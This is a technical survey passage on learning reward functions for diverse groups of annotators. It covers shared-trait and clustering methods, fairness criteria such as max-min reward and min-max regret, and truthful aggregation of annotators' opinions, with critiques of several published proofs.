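The most valuable addition to a preference dataset is a code that links each annotator's answers. The code can be random. Each annotator should answer at least three questions, and preferably many more, because separating similar groups takes far more data than the minimum needed to make groups identifiable.

If people will answer only once, collectors should offer three or more clearly different responses and record all of them, including those people rejected. They should assign prompts and responses at random, or record how they chose them, so that analysts can separate what people wanted from what they happened to see. Variety among annotators also matters. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves that, for models that give each known user personal weights on shared reward features, efficient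 learning requires users whose weights cover every direction that could change the best response.

If the types of user are already known, a panel with one member of each type can reveal the average reward. Suppose Ana and Ben vote on the same pair. They both pick the religious reply 8.7% of the time and the secular one 23.7% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is $e^{-1}$, and −1 is the sum of their reward gaps, 1 and −2. Shirali and colleagues use this to build a version of DPO that trains only on unanimous votes. With three simulated types and an 8-billion-parameter model, it agreed with the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO on anonymous labels. But they resampled the panel's votes on every pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators. They also prove that with more than three types, any loss of this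 kind that reliably finds the best policy for the average reward must ignore votes on which the panel disagrees.

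## Learning rewards from small groups and sparse feedback

Even when we know everyone's group, a small group's reward function is hard to estimate because few labels come from its members. When votes on a pair are split almost evenly, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is about $2/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ votes. If a minority supplies 1% of 10,000 votes, the error is 0.2 for the minority and 0.02 for the majority. This is a problem for fairness because a policy trained to protect the worst-off group depends most on that group's reward function, which may be the least accurate.

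Reward models that generalise across prompts need even more data. Suppose again that rewards are linear, $r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \psi(x,y)$, with $d$ features and a separate preference vector $w_u$ for each group $u$. If we fit each group to its own $n_u$ labels, then with probability $1-\delta$ the typical error in its predicted reward gaps is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n_u}}$$

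Halving this bound takes about four times as many labels from the same group, and other groups' labels don't help. GPT-2's final layer has 768 features, so a group with 100 labels has far more unknown weights than labels.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF, which fits each group's reward model separately, performed worse for the minority as the minority's share of the data shrank. The minority needed about 20% of the data before its scores came close to the majority's.

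### Sharing features between groups

Separate reward models each have to learn the groups' common tastes from only part of the data. SharedRep-RLHF instead writes each group's preference vector as a mix of shared traits:

$$w_u = B\,a_u$$

Each of the $K$ columns of the matrix $B$ describes one trait as a list of $d$ feature weights. The vector $a_u$ contains group $u$'s weights on the traits. These weights are non-negative and sum to one. (The paper writes $\theta_u$ for $w_u$ and $w_u$ for $a_u$.) If the traits were clarity, religious comfort and secular comfort, Ana's group might have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and Ben's 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

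The method fits $B$ and all the $a_u$ together by maximising the likelihood of all the labels, scoring each label with its own group's weights. In a neural network, this means adding a shared linear layer on top of the language model, followed by one output per group. Mukherjee and colleagues assume the developer already knows the groups, and suggest clustering the annotators first if the groups are unknown. They then train a max-min policy on the fitted rewards.

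With 50 groups and 768 features, separate models have 38,400 weights to estimate. A model with five shared traits has 3,840 weights in $B$ and 200 free mixing weights. Every group's labels help estimate $B$, so a small group's own labels only have to determine its four free mixing weights.

### Does the error depend on the whole dataset?

The paper's main theoretical claim is that sharing replaces $n_u$ in the error bound with $n$, the total number of labels across all groups. A group with 100 of 10,000 labels would then get a bound ten times smaller, as if all the labels were its own.

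This can't be true in general. With two groups and $K = 2$, the columns of $B$ can be the two groups' preference vectors, with weights of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The joint fit is then identical to two separate fits. If the minority had supplied only one label, its estimated reward function would depend on that label alone, however many the majority supplied. The proof goes wrong when it adds up the groups' errors, because it treats the error vector as the same for every group and takes it outside the sum.

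A correct bound needs a separate term for learning the group's own weights. Even if we knew $B$ exactly, estimating $K$ mixing weights from $n_u$ labels would leave an error of order $\sqrt{K/n_u}$, so the group's own sample size still matters. The improvement can be large, but it requires more groups than traits. Ignoring constants, with 100 labels, the error is about $\sqrt{5/100} \approx 0.22$ for 5 weights, compared with $\sqrt{768/100} \approx 2.8$ for 768.

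Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, when the two methods produce different policies for a group and the dataset is large enough, the shared estimate gives the better policy by at least a fixed margin. Each allowed reward model has a largest reward gap between two responses to the same prompt, and the margin is proportional to the smallest of these gaps across models. But one allowed model gives every response a reward of zero, so the margin is zero and the theorem guarantees no advantage.

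The same bound affects the training algorithm. To avoid relying on uncertain rewards, SharedRep-RLHF subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, a standard precaution when no new labels can be collected. But it calculates the penalty from the whole dataset and subtracts the same amount for a minority with 100 labels as for a majority with 9,900.

### The cost of identifying the worst-off group

Max-min training also requires identifying the worst-off group. If two groups' expected rewards differ by 0.02, errors of just over 0.01 in opposite directions can reverse their order, and training then prioritizes the wrong group.

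Mukherjee and colleagues derive how many labels are enough to bring the policy's max-min reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. One part of this number grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, as in ordinary RLHF. The other part is for identifying the worst-off group, and it depends on the gap $\Delta$ between that group and the next one, measured by the entropy of each group's own best policy. This part grows like $1/\Delta^4$, with an extra logarithmic factor when $\Delta$ is small, so halving $\Delta$ multiplies it by about 16.

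This probably overstates how much data is needed. The proof bounds the divergence between the true and estimated policies by a multiple of the reward error, but for small errors the divergence is proportional to the error's square. Using the square would reduce $1/\Delta^4$ to roughly $1/\Delta^2$. Training also may not need to identify the worst-off group. If we estimate every group's expected reward to within $\varepsilon$ for every policy, the lowest estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true lowest reward, even if it belongs to a different group, so confusing two nearly tied groups does little harm. The data requirement matters more to a developer who wants to identify the worst-off group, for example to recruit more annotators from it.

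### Results with small minorities

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with simulated preferences. In the film-review task, GPT-2 continued reviews from their first few words. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score gave 70% of its weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In the mathematics task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved school problems. Both groups gave correct answers a weight of 20%. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, while the minority gave it to detailed, step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score. The last row is for a max-min policy trained on the true rewards.

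| Minority share | Films, MaxMin-RLHF | Films, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On film reviews, sharing helped the minority at every size tested. It also helped the majority, which scored 0.693 with sharing and 0.445 without when the minority supplied 1% of the labels. The majority's own reward model was probably accurate even without sharing, because it had the other 99% of the labels. The lower score more likely came from optimizing the policy for an inaccurate minority reward, which hurt both groups.

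The mathematics results are less consistent. With a 5% minority, SharedRep-RLHF more than doubled the minority's score and raised the share of its answers that beat those of the true-reward policy from 5% to 25%. But MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%. MaxMin-RLHF also did better with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, and SharedRep-RLHF did best with the fewest minority labels. Sample size can't explain either pattern. These differences are many times larger than the reported margins of error, so they probably reflect variation between training runs that the margins don't include.

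The third task used the HH conversations, with a majority that cared mostly about harmlessness and a minority that cared only about helpfulness. The majority was the worse-off group. With a 1% minority, sharing raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the minority's gain, but sharing made the result worse by the max-min standard, which is based on the lowest group score. By that standard, sharing did better in all four film settings, three of the five mathematics settings and neither of the two dialogue settings.

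All three tasks had two groups and at least two traits, so the shared structure placed no restriction on the reward functions. The gains must come from the training process. Each step that improves the majority's reward function may also change the minority's while the two groups' weights on the shared layer are still similar. This would help when the groups have something in common, as in the film task, where both liked brevity.

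When there are many groups and few traits, the restriction limits which reward functions the model can learn, and this can harm small groups. Suppose most annotators belong to groups that differ in how much they value brevity and formality, while 1% care mainly about religious content. With $K = 2$, the best fit uses both traits for brevity and formality, because these explain more labels. The small group's reward function then has to be a mix of brevity and formality, and collecting more labels from everyone else won't correct it.

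### How many reward functions to learn

The same tension arises when we choose how finely to divide people, and it explains the two opposing terms in Park and colleagues' bound. If $N$ people each label one pair $m$ times and we divide them into $K$ equal groups, the average squared error in a person's reward gap is roughly

$$V_K + \frac{4K}{Nm}$$

The first term, $V_K$, is the variance of the true gaps within a group. This is the bias from grouping, which more labels can't reduce. The second term is the variance from having few labels. For 30 people whose true gaps are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the errors are:

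| Labels per person | One function | Three groups | Six groups | One per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.346 | 0.077 | 0.089 | 0.400 |
| 50 | 0.336 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.080 |
| 500 | 0.333 | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

A separate function for each person is even worse than a single function for everyone when there are 10 labels per person, but it is the best choice when there are 500. These figures assume that we sort people into the right groups, which is hardest when there are few labels.

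### Clustering users from sparse labels

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) addresses this problem for robots that serve many users. Its example is a powered exoskeleton, which US regulators treat as a medical device whose software needs validation. Validating a separate policy for every user would be impractical, so the developer fixes a small number of policies in advance. Each user watches short stretches of movement and labels each one good or bad. Unlike a comparison, which depends only on differences in reward, a label also depends on the reward's level relative to that user's own standard of "good".

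Their method, PREC, works in three stages:

1. It pools everyone's recorded movements and trains a network to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. This stage ignores the labels, so labelling mistakes can't affect it. The network's internal representation then stays fixed.
2. It fits $K$ small reward models on top of this representation by EM.
3. It trains one policy for each reward model.

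The second stage uses a compromise between hard and soft assignment that Kim and colleagues call leaky EM. A user's labels count fully towards their own cluster and 5% towards each of the others. In a population of 30, a cluster of 15 gets about 5% of its total weight from outsiders, and a cluster of two gets 41%. This stabilises small clusters by pulling their reward functions towards everyone else's, which reduces variance but adds bias, most of all for the smallest groups. Kim and colleagues prove that each round improves a lower bound on the likelihood, but this doesn't guarantee that the clusters are right.

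They tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots. Each of 30 scripted users gave its own weights to three qualities, such as posture, energy use and regularity of gait, and labelled 50 stretches of movement. The table gives silhouette scores averaged over the robots. A score near 1 means users' true weights are much closer to those of their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster's, and a score near 0 means the clusters overlap.

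| | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 5 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a network to each user, then cluster | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Cluster users by the movements they liked and disliked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Fit weights on the true qualities to each user, then cluster | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

PREC did best, even though one of the other methods was given the three qualities that mattered. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the other methods relying on estimates for individual users, which are unreliable with 50 labels. Part of PREC's lead at five clusters may instead come from its use of EM, which can leave clusters empty, whereas k-means fills them all. Empty clusters would raise the score in the tests where users formed only two or three groups.

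They compared policies by how much each user valued the resulting movements, with 50 or 100 labels per user depending on the robot. With three or five clusters, PREC had the highest average value, the highest average among the worst-off 30% of users and the highest geometric mean on all four robots. It beat both a single policy and per-user policies, and mostly still did when noise altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

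The label-free representation and the leak both helped on the two-legged Walker2d robot but made little difference on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, the worst-off 30% averaged 0.48 with the full method, 0.36 without the leak, 0.43 without the representation and 0.19 without either. On HalfCheetah, all four versions were between 0.54 and 0.58.

A further test on the one-legged Hopper robot varied the number of labels per user. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC generally did much better than per-user policies, but with 500 the per-user policies had the highest average value and geometric mean, much as in the calculation above. The single policy was among the best for the worst-off users when labels were scarce, but became much worse for them between 100 and 500 labels. One explanation is that a poorly estimated pooled reward keeps the policy close to average behaviour, which few users strongly dislike,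 while a well-estimated pooled reward favours the majority.

These results are good evidence for clustering when feedback is sparse and users' tastes follow a simple formula. Real users may have standards that three fixed qualities don't describe, and the researchers leave tests on people and physical robots to future work.

### A reward function for each user

Methods that model each user separately also need a way to use other users' data. In variational preference learning (VPL), a neural network takes a user's labelled examples and outputs a probability distribution over a short hidden vector describing that user. A shared reward model takes this vector as an extra input. Training penalises distributions far from a common starting distribution, so a user with few labels gets a reward function close to the average user's.

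VPL scored below PREC in Kim and colleagues' sparse-data test. They attribute this to having too few labels to determine the hidden vector. However, they had adapted VPL from language models to good/bad labels on movements and simplified several parts, so the result is weak evidence of how VPL performs on text.

Low-rank methods such as LoRe use the same algebra as SharedRep-RLHF, with an individual in place of each group. The factorisation suits individuals better than groups, because a dataset usually has far more users than traits, so the shared structure does reduce the number of unknowns. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines what users have in common with a personal component for each. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to use shared structure under weaker assumptions about what the users' reward functions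 have in common.

A new user's labels are only useful for choosing weights if the shared reward functions differ. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* that they often don't. They studied mixtures like MiCRo, in which a router weights several reward heads according to the prompt. On a dataset of Reddit answers, an ordinary mixture's router spread its weight almost evenly, and the heads' reward gaps had an average correlation of 0.59. The researchers then added three terms to the training loss. Two encourage the router to favour few heads on each prompt and to use all the heads across prompts, and the third discourages correlation between the heads' reward gaps. The average correlation fell to 0.01.

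The extra terms greatly improved adaptation. When only the router was updated on 50 examples, the mixture gained 25.8 points on RPR with the terms and 9.6 without them. Each gain is measured from that model's own starting point, so these figures don't show how much more accurate the first model ended up. RPR's preferences also follow written criteria, which may be easier to separate than the tastes of real people. On the Reddit data, the extra terms reduced accuracy slightly, from 72.9% to 70.2%, just below the 70.7% of a single reward function.

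### When the users are diverse enough

Kang notes that evidence for personalised reward models is mixed, with some studies finding that a single model does as well or better. His theorem on user diversity is an attempt to explain when personal data should help. In his model, user $i$ has the reward function

$$r_i(x,y) = a_i \cdot h(x,y)$$

where $h$ is a vector of shared features that the system has to learn and $a_i$ is the user's personal weights. Suppose the learned features are wrong by $g(x,y)$. User $i$'s choices reveal the error only through $a_i \cdot g$, and its average square over users is $g^\top G\, g$, where $G$ is the average of $a_i a_i^\top$. If users' weights point in every direction, $G$ has full rank and every error affects somebody's choices. Kang's condition is weaker. It only requires users to reveal errors that would change somebody's best response.

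When the condition holds, a simple learner that repeatedly refits the model and favours responses it currently scores highly has a total loss that stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. The loss is the reward given up by recommending the response that the model ranks first instead of the user's true favourite. With a fixed dataset, the number of labels needed for an average loss of $\varepsilon$ grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each tenfold reduction in average loss requires the same number of extra labels. When the condition fails, the theorem shows that, for a broad class of learners, total loss grows at least like the logarithm of the number of rounds.

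The condition is therefore both necessary and sufficient as Kang states it, but the necessity claim appears to be vacuous. His assumptions require every user's favourite response to beat the runner-up by at least a fixed margin in every reward model under consideration, so two such models that assign nearly equal rewards must agree on the favourites. The lower bound needs two nearly indistinguishable models with different favourites, which the assumptions appear to rule out. Kang's guarantee for fixed datasets doesn't list diversity among its conditions.

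Diversity in the training data matters more clearly for people who join later. If nobody in the data cares about religion, the shared features don't need to represent it, and the current users lose nothing. But when Ana, who does care about religion, joins, no weighting of those features can describe what she wants, however many questions she answers.

Kang simulated ten users over 400,000 comparisons. Most of the loss came early, as the theorem predicts. However, the simulation used about 40,000 comparisons per user, far more than a real system could expect. He also ran it only on a population that his diagnostic rated as diverse, so it doesn't test what happens without diversity.

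## What it means for a policy to serve every group

A developer who knew every group's reward function exactly would still have to choose one policy for groups that want different things. That choice requires a standard for trading off one group's reward against another's. Every such standard rests on a moral view, and most also require the groups' rewards to be comparable in ways that preference data can't establish.

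### Four standards

Let $J_k(\pi)$ be the average reward that group $k$ gets from policy $\pi$, over all prompts and over the policy's responses to them. As before, $\eta_k$ is the group's share of the population.

The *weighted average reward* treats every person's reward as equally important:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_k \eta_k\, J_k(\pi)$$

This is the utilitarian standard. People who didn't know which group they would belong to and wanted the highest expected reward would choose it. Each group's weight should be its share of the people who will use the system, which can differ from its share of the labels.

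*Max-min reward* looks only at the group with the lowest reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_k \; J_k(\pi)$$

Chakraborty and colleagues take this standard from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. The moral case for it is that small gains for many people shouldn't outweigh a serious loss for those who already have least.

*Min-max regret*, which Chidambaram and colleagues use, compares each group with what it could have had:

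$$\min_\pi \; \max_k \; \big[\,J_k(\pi_k^*) - J_k(\pi)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi_k^*$ is the group's own best policy, so the bracket is what the group loses by sharing a policy. The aim is for no group to lose much more than the others.

*Nash welfare*, as used here, multiplies the groups' gains over the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \prod_k \big[\,J_k(\pi) - J_k(\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\big]$$

The best policy maximizes the product of the groups' gains among policies that leave no group worse off than before training. This treats training as a bargain from which every group should benefit, since the product is zero if any group gains nothing. Switching from the best policy to any other would change the groups' gains by percentages that add up to zero or less.

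Halpern and colleagues compare averages and products using two responses. One is worth 2 to everybody, and the other is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the values for the two halves gives 4 for the first and 3 for the second, so ranking by product puts the response with broad appeal first.

A shared policy incurs the same KL penalty for every group, so the penalty doesn't affect which group is worst off under that policy. But it can make a group's regret negative. The penalty keeps the group's own best policy close to the reference, so a shared policy that moves further away can earn the group more reward. Chidambaram and colleagues count negative regret as zero and add the penalty separately.

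### One example, four answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Group 1, with 80% of users, values them at 4, 3 and 0, and group 2, with the other 20%, values them at 0, 1 and 2. We ignore the KL penalty and assume the reference policy gives each response a third of the time.

| Standard | Best policy | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Always $a$ | 4 | 0 |
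| Max-min reward | $b$ half the time, $c$ half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Min-max regret | Always $b$ | 3 | 1 |
| Nash welfare | $b$ 89%, $c$ 11% | 2.67 | 1.11 |

The weighted average is highest for $a$, at 3.2, compared with 2.6 for $b$ and 0.4 for $c$. The max-min reward policy mixes $b$ and $c$, because always giving $b$ would leave group 2 with a reward of only 1. The min-max regret policy always gives $b$, which leaves each group 1 below the reward from its favourite. Any other policy would leave at least one group further below.

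Adding 2 to all of group 2's rewards makes them 2, 3 and 4. This doesn't change group 2's choices, so no comparison can detect it. But max-min reward now chooses to always give $b$, so both groups get 3. If we add 4 instead, it chooses $a$, group 2's least favourite response, and if we subtract 2, it chooses $c$. Any of the three responses can therefore count as fair, depending on a constant that nobody can observe.

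| Group 2's rewards | Weighted average | Max-min reward | Min-max regret | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0, 1, 2) | $a$ | $b$ 50%, $c$ 50% | $b$ | $b$ 89%, $c$ 11% |
| Add 2 | $a$ | $b$ | $b$ | $b$ 89%, $c$ 11% |
| Add 4 | $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | $b$ 89%, $c$ 11% |
| Double | $a$ | $b$ 80%, $c$ 20% | $b$ 80%, $c$ 20% | $b$ 89%, $c$ 11% |

Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its regret, because the constant raises the group's best reward and its actual reward equally. Doubling group 2's rewards, however, raises its regret under $b$ to 2 and shifts a fifth of the probability to $c$. Such scaling can also change which option has the highest weighted average, but here group 2's rewards would have to be more than four times as large before $b$ beat $a$.

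### Comparing rewards between groups

The standards therefore require different kinds of comparability between groups' rewards. The weighted average and min-max regret need a common unit, so that a gain of 1 means as much to one group as to another. Max-min reward needs a common unit and a common zero. Nash welfare needs neither, because adding a constant to one group's rewards leaves its gains unchanged, and rescaling its rewards multiplies every policy's product of gains by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

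The Bradley–Terry model sets a unit for rewards by fixing the amount of noise in people's answers, but people can answer consistently because they care a lot or because they read carefully. If the members of group 2 had the same preferences but answered more erratically, their fitted rewards could be half as large. The min-max regret policy would then choose $a$ a third of the time and $b$ the rest, so the group would lose influence.

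Comparisons don't determine where zero reward is, so a developer who uses max-min reward has to choose. One option is to rescale each group's rewards so that its worst response is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, much as the analyses of distortion assume. Regret then equals 1 minus reward, and both standards lead to giving $b$ 80% of the time and $c$ 20%. However, this rescaling treats a group that hardly cares as though it had as much at stake as one that cares intensely.

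Another option is to set each group's zero at the reward of its own best policy, which turns max-min reward into min-max regret. The two standards differ only in where the zero is, and we can work out the zero for min-max regret from comparisons. Min-max regret is also practical for methods based on DPO. Chidambaram and colleagues calculate regret from the groups' policies alone, because the unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO.

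The choice of zero matters most when one group has little to gain. Suppose the responses are worth only 0, 0.1 and 0.2 to group 2. Max-min reward would give $c$ about 94% of the time, which reduces group 1's reward from 4 to 0.19 in order to raise group 2's from 0 to 0.19. Min-max regret would give $a$ 82% of the time and $b$ otherwise. The second result seems much more reasonable, since group 2's near-random choices suggest its members barely care which response they get.

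But regret depends on responses the policy never gives. If we add a response $d$ to the original example, worth 4 to group 2 and −10 to group 1, group 2's best option is worth 4 instead of 2, so its regret for every other response rises by 2. The min-max regret policy changes from always giving $b$ to giving $b$ and $c$ equally often, and still never gives $d$. Adding $d$ doesn't change max-min reward.

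Nash welfare similarly depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy always gave $a$, any change would make group 1 worse off, so the policy would have to stay at $a$. A model that already favours the majority would keep doing so, even though the method is meant to find a fair bargain. Park and colleagues mention a version that measures each person's gain from their own minimum reward. In the example, this version always gives $b$. It avoids the bias of the reference policy but depends on which bad responses are on the list.

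Collecting more comparisons won't determine the zero point of each user's reward. Halpern and colleagues report that, in linear models, two comparisons per annotator can identify the distribution of preferences, and conclude that a developer could then optimise any welfare function. That conclusion is too strong for max-min reward, because even a complete record of everyone's choices doesn't determine the constant added to each user's reward. Labels of "good" and "bad", like those in the robot experiments above, do provide a zero, but a demanding user may set it higher than others do.

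### Does entropy identify the worst-off group?

A lemma by Mukherjee and colleagues seems to avoid the problem. According to the lemma, the worst-off group under the max-min policy is the one whose own best policy has the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and is zero for a policy that always gives the same response. Since we can work out a group's best policy from its choices, the lemma would let us find the worst-off group without knowing the constants.

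It can't be true in general. If we add 10 to both of Ana's rewards, she can't be the worst off under any policy, but her best policy and its entropy don't change.

To see what the lemma requires, recall that a group's reward minus the KL penalty equals

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_k(x)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k^*)$$

The first term is the highest penalised reward any policy could achieve for the group, and any constant added to the group's rewards ends up there. The proof compares only the second terms, which is valid if the first term is the same for every group. The developer would therefore have to shift each group's rewards until their best achievable penalised rewards were equal. Max-min training then minimises the largest alignment gap, which is a form of min-max regret.

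Even then, the lemma fails. When two groups have different best policies, the max-min policy leaves both equally far below their own maximum. If one were further below, moving the policy slightly towards that group's best policy would help it. So neither group is worse off, whatever the entropies of their best policies. With $\beta = 1$ and an even reference policy, the normalised max-min policy for Ana and Ben gives the religious reply 40% of the time. Both lose about 0.25, although their best policies have different entropies, 0.58 and 0.37. The error is in the proof's last step, which replaces an average over the shared policy's responses with an average over the group's own best policy's responses.

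This also undermines the estimate of how many labels a developer needs to identify the worst-off group, because the gap used in that estimate comes from the entropies.

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to a constant, but argue that assuming linear rewards makes the groups comparable. That assumption does determine which group is worst off, but the answer depends on how the developer measures the features. Suppose the only feature is length in hundreds of words, and the first group gives it a weight of −1 and the second a weight of +1. A 200-word reply is worth −2 to the first group and 2 to the second. If we instead measure length as hundreds of words above 300, the same reply is worth 1 to the first group and −1 to the second. Each group still prefers the same replies as before, but the second group is now worse off than the first.

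### Small groups and extreme groups

Max-min reward, min-max regret and the product of gains don't depend on how large the groups are. If group 2 were one person in a million, every policy in the first table would stay the same, including the weighted average's, which is $a$. It seems hard to justify reducing almost everyone's reward from 4 to 1.5 for one person's sake.

A defender of these standards can reply that they exist to protect minorities, and that a standard that lets the larger group's size decide will never do that. I would find this convincing for a group of 20% if we were sure the group was real.

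The reply is weaker when the group is a tiny inferred cluster, which may consist of careless annotators. A compromise is to raise each group's gain to the power of its population share before multiplying. In the example, this reduces the probability of $c$ from 11% to 4%.

Extreme preferences count in a group's favour under min-max regret but can count against it under max-min reward. If group 2's original rewards are multiplied by ten, to 0, 10 and 20, min-max regret gives $c$ 69% of the time and $b$ otherwise, because group 2 has so much to lose. Max-min reward gives $a$ 64% of the time and $b$ otherwise, because even an occasional $b$ makes group 2 look well off.

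None of the standards depends on whether a preference deserves to be satisfied. If a group wants abusive replies, its regret counts like any other group's. A developer who objects has to make a separate moral decision to rule out those replies before applying the standard.

### Dividing a group

Suppose group 2's rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are averages over two equal halves. One half values the responses at 0, 2 and 0, and the other at 0, 0 and 4. If we treat the halves as separate groups, the weighted average still picks $a$, but max-min reward now gives $b$ two thirds of the time and $c$ one third. Min-max regret, which previously always gave $b$, now gives $a$ and $c$ half the time each, and all three groups have a regret of 2.

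So a developer who fits two groups would train a policy that always compromises, and one who fits three would train a policy that alternates between extremes. The data often don't determine how many groups there are (see the section on inferring groups).

Averages can hide badly served people, so one response is to divide people as finely as possible, until each person is a group. But then the least accurate reward functions have the most influence, and one unusual person can determine the policy for everyone. Splitting a group into identical halves is less of a problem because it doesn't affect max-min reward or min-max regret, though it gives the group a second factor in the unweighted product.

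### Averaging over prompts

Because $J_k$ is an average over prompts, a group can have a high score and still get bad replies on one topic. Ben might get excellent answers about cooking and programming but unwanted religious comfort every time he mentions a bereavement. If few prompts are about bereavement, those replies will barely lower his average.

Applying the standard to each prompt separately would prevent this, but it would also rule out useful trades. Suppose two prompts are equally common and the groups disagree about both. On the first, getting its way is worth 3 to group 1 and 1 to group 2, and on the second these values are reversed. A group that doesn't get its way gets 0. Applying max-min reward to each prompt separately gives each group 0.75. Applying it to the average over both prompts lets each group have its way on the prompt it cares more about, which gives each group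 an average of 1.5.

A developer could allow trades in general but set a minimum reward for sensitive topics. The developer would then have to decide which topics are sensitive and choose a minimum for each. Choosing those minimums again requires a zero point for the reward, which comparisons don't provide.

### Exaggeration and truthful reporting

Annotators who know how a developer will combine their answers may have a reason to misreport them. In ordinary comparisons, they can exaggerate their preferences by answering more consistently than they honestly would. If Ana picked the religious reply every time instead of 73% of the time, the maximum likelihood estimate of her reward gap would grow without limit, which would give her more influence under min-max regret.

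*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (the survey mentioned earlier) describes measuring this incentive in auctions as the most one participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. The best lie is hard to find, however, and a search that misses it underestimates the possible gain, which makes the system look safer than it is.

Park and colleagues study exaggeration for a family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum. If a response is worth $r_i$ to person $i$, its combined reward for $N$ people is

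$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the rule is defined as the plain average. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest individual reward. At $\alpha = -1$, the responses in the example score 1.54, 2.18 and 0.19, so $b$ ranks first.

The rule takes the lowest group reward for each response before the policy is trained, so it differs from max-min reward as defined above, which uses the lowest group average. The lowest rewards for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0, 1 and 0, so the minimum rule always gives $b$, although an equal mix of $b$ and $c$ would raise the lower of the two groups' averages from 1 to 1.5. Max-min reward is fair on average over many replies. The minimum rule is meant to make every reply acceptable, which makes more sense for someone who asks only once.

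Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards doesn't affect the family's choices, but adding one to a single person's rewards does, unless $\alpha = 0$. Park and colleagues also propose a version that avoids rewards. Each annotator states a probability for every answer, and the developer combines these opinions:

$$P(a) \;\propto\; \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(a)^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0$, this becomes the geometric mean. Each annotator's probabilities add up to 1, which fixes the missing constant. Park and colleagues state that the reward and probability versions are equivalent under the Plackett–Luce model if all annotators' rewards have a common lower bound, but that condition isn't sufficient. If two annotators' rewards for two answers are (0, 1) and (2, 0), the minimum rule gives a 50–50 split using rewards and 69–31 using probabilities. The versions agree if the sum of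 $e^{r_i}$ over the answers is the same for every annotator.

Their example of exaggeration uses the minimum rule. One annotator gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6, and everyone else gives it 0.2. The lowest probabilities for the two answers are 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to a combined opinion of one third and two thirds. If that annotator instead reports 13/15 for the first answer, the lowest probabilities become 0.2 and 2/15, and the combined opinion becomes 0.6 and 0.4, which is the annotator's true opinion, however many people disagree.

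To remove this incentive, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges people for the harm their reports cause to others. Let $d(P_i, p)$ be the distance between annotator $i$'s opinion and a combined opinion $p$. The developer chooses the $p$ with the smallest total distance, $\hat p$, and charges annotator $i$

$$c_i = \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, \hat p) \;-\; \min_p \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, p)$$

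Annotator $i$'s charge is the others' total distance from the result, minus what that total would have been without annotator $i$. The annotator's own distance plus this charge equals everyone's total distance, minus an amount that the annotator can't influence. The developer's rule minimises everyone's total distance when the annotator tells the truth, so the annotator can't gain by lying.

Suppose distance is squared and three annotators believe the first answer should have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If all three report truthfully, the result is 0.33, and the distance and charge for the dissenter, who believes 0.6, add up to 0.107. If the dissenter reported 1 instead, the result would move closer to 0.6, to 0.47, but the sum would rise to 0.160.

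Park and colleagues prove that their rules for combining opinions are truthful in this sense when paired with suitable distances. The guarantee depends on annotators caring about exactly the distance that matches the chosen $\alpha$ and being able to weigh it against money. Park and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the charges as taxes, or that a company could adjust what it pays annotators.

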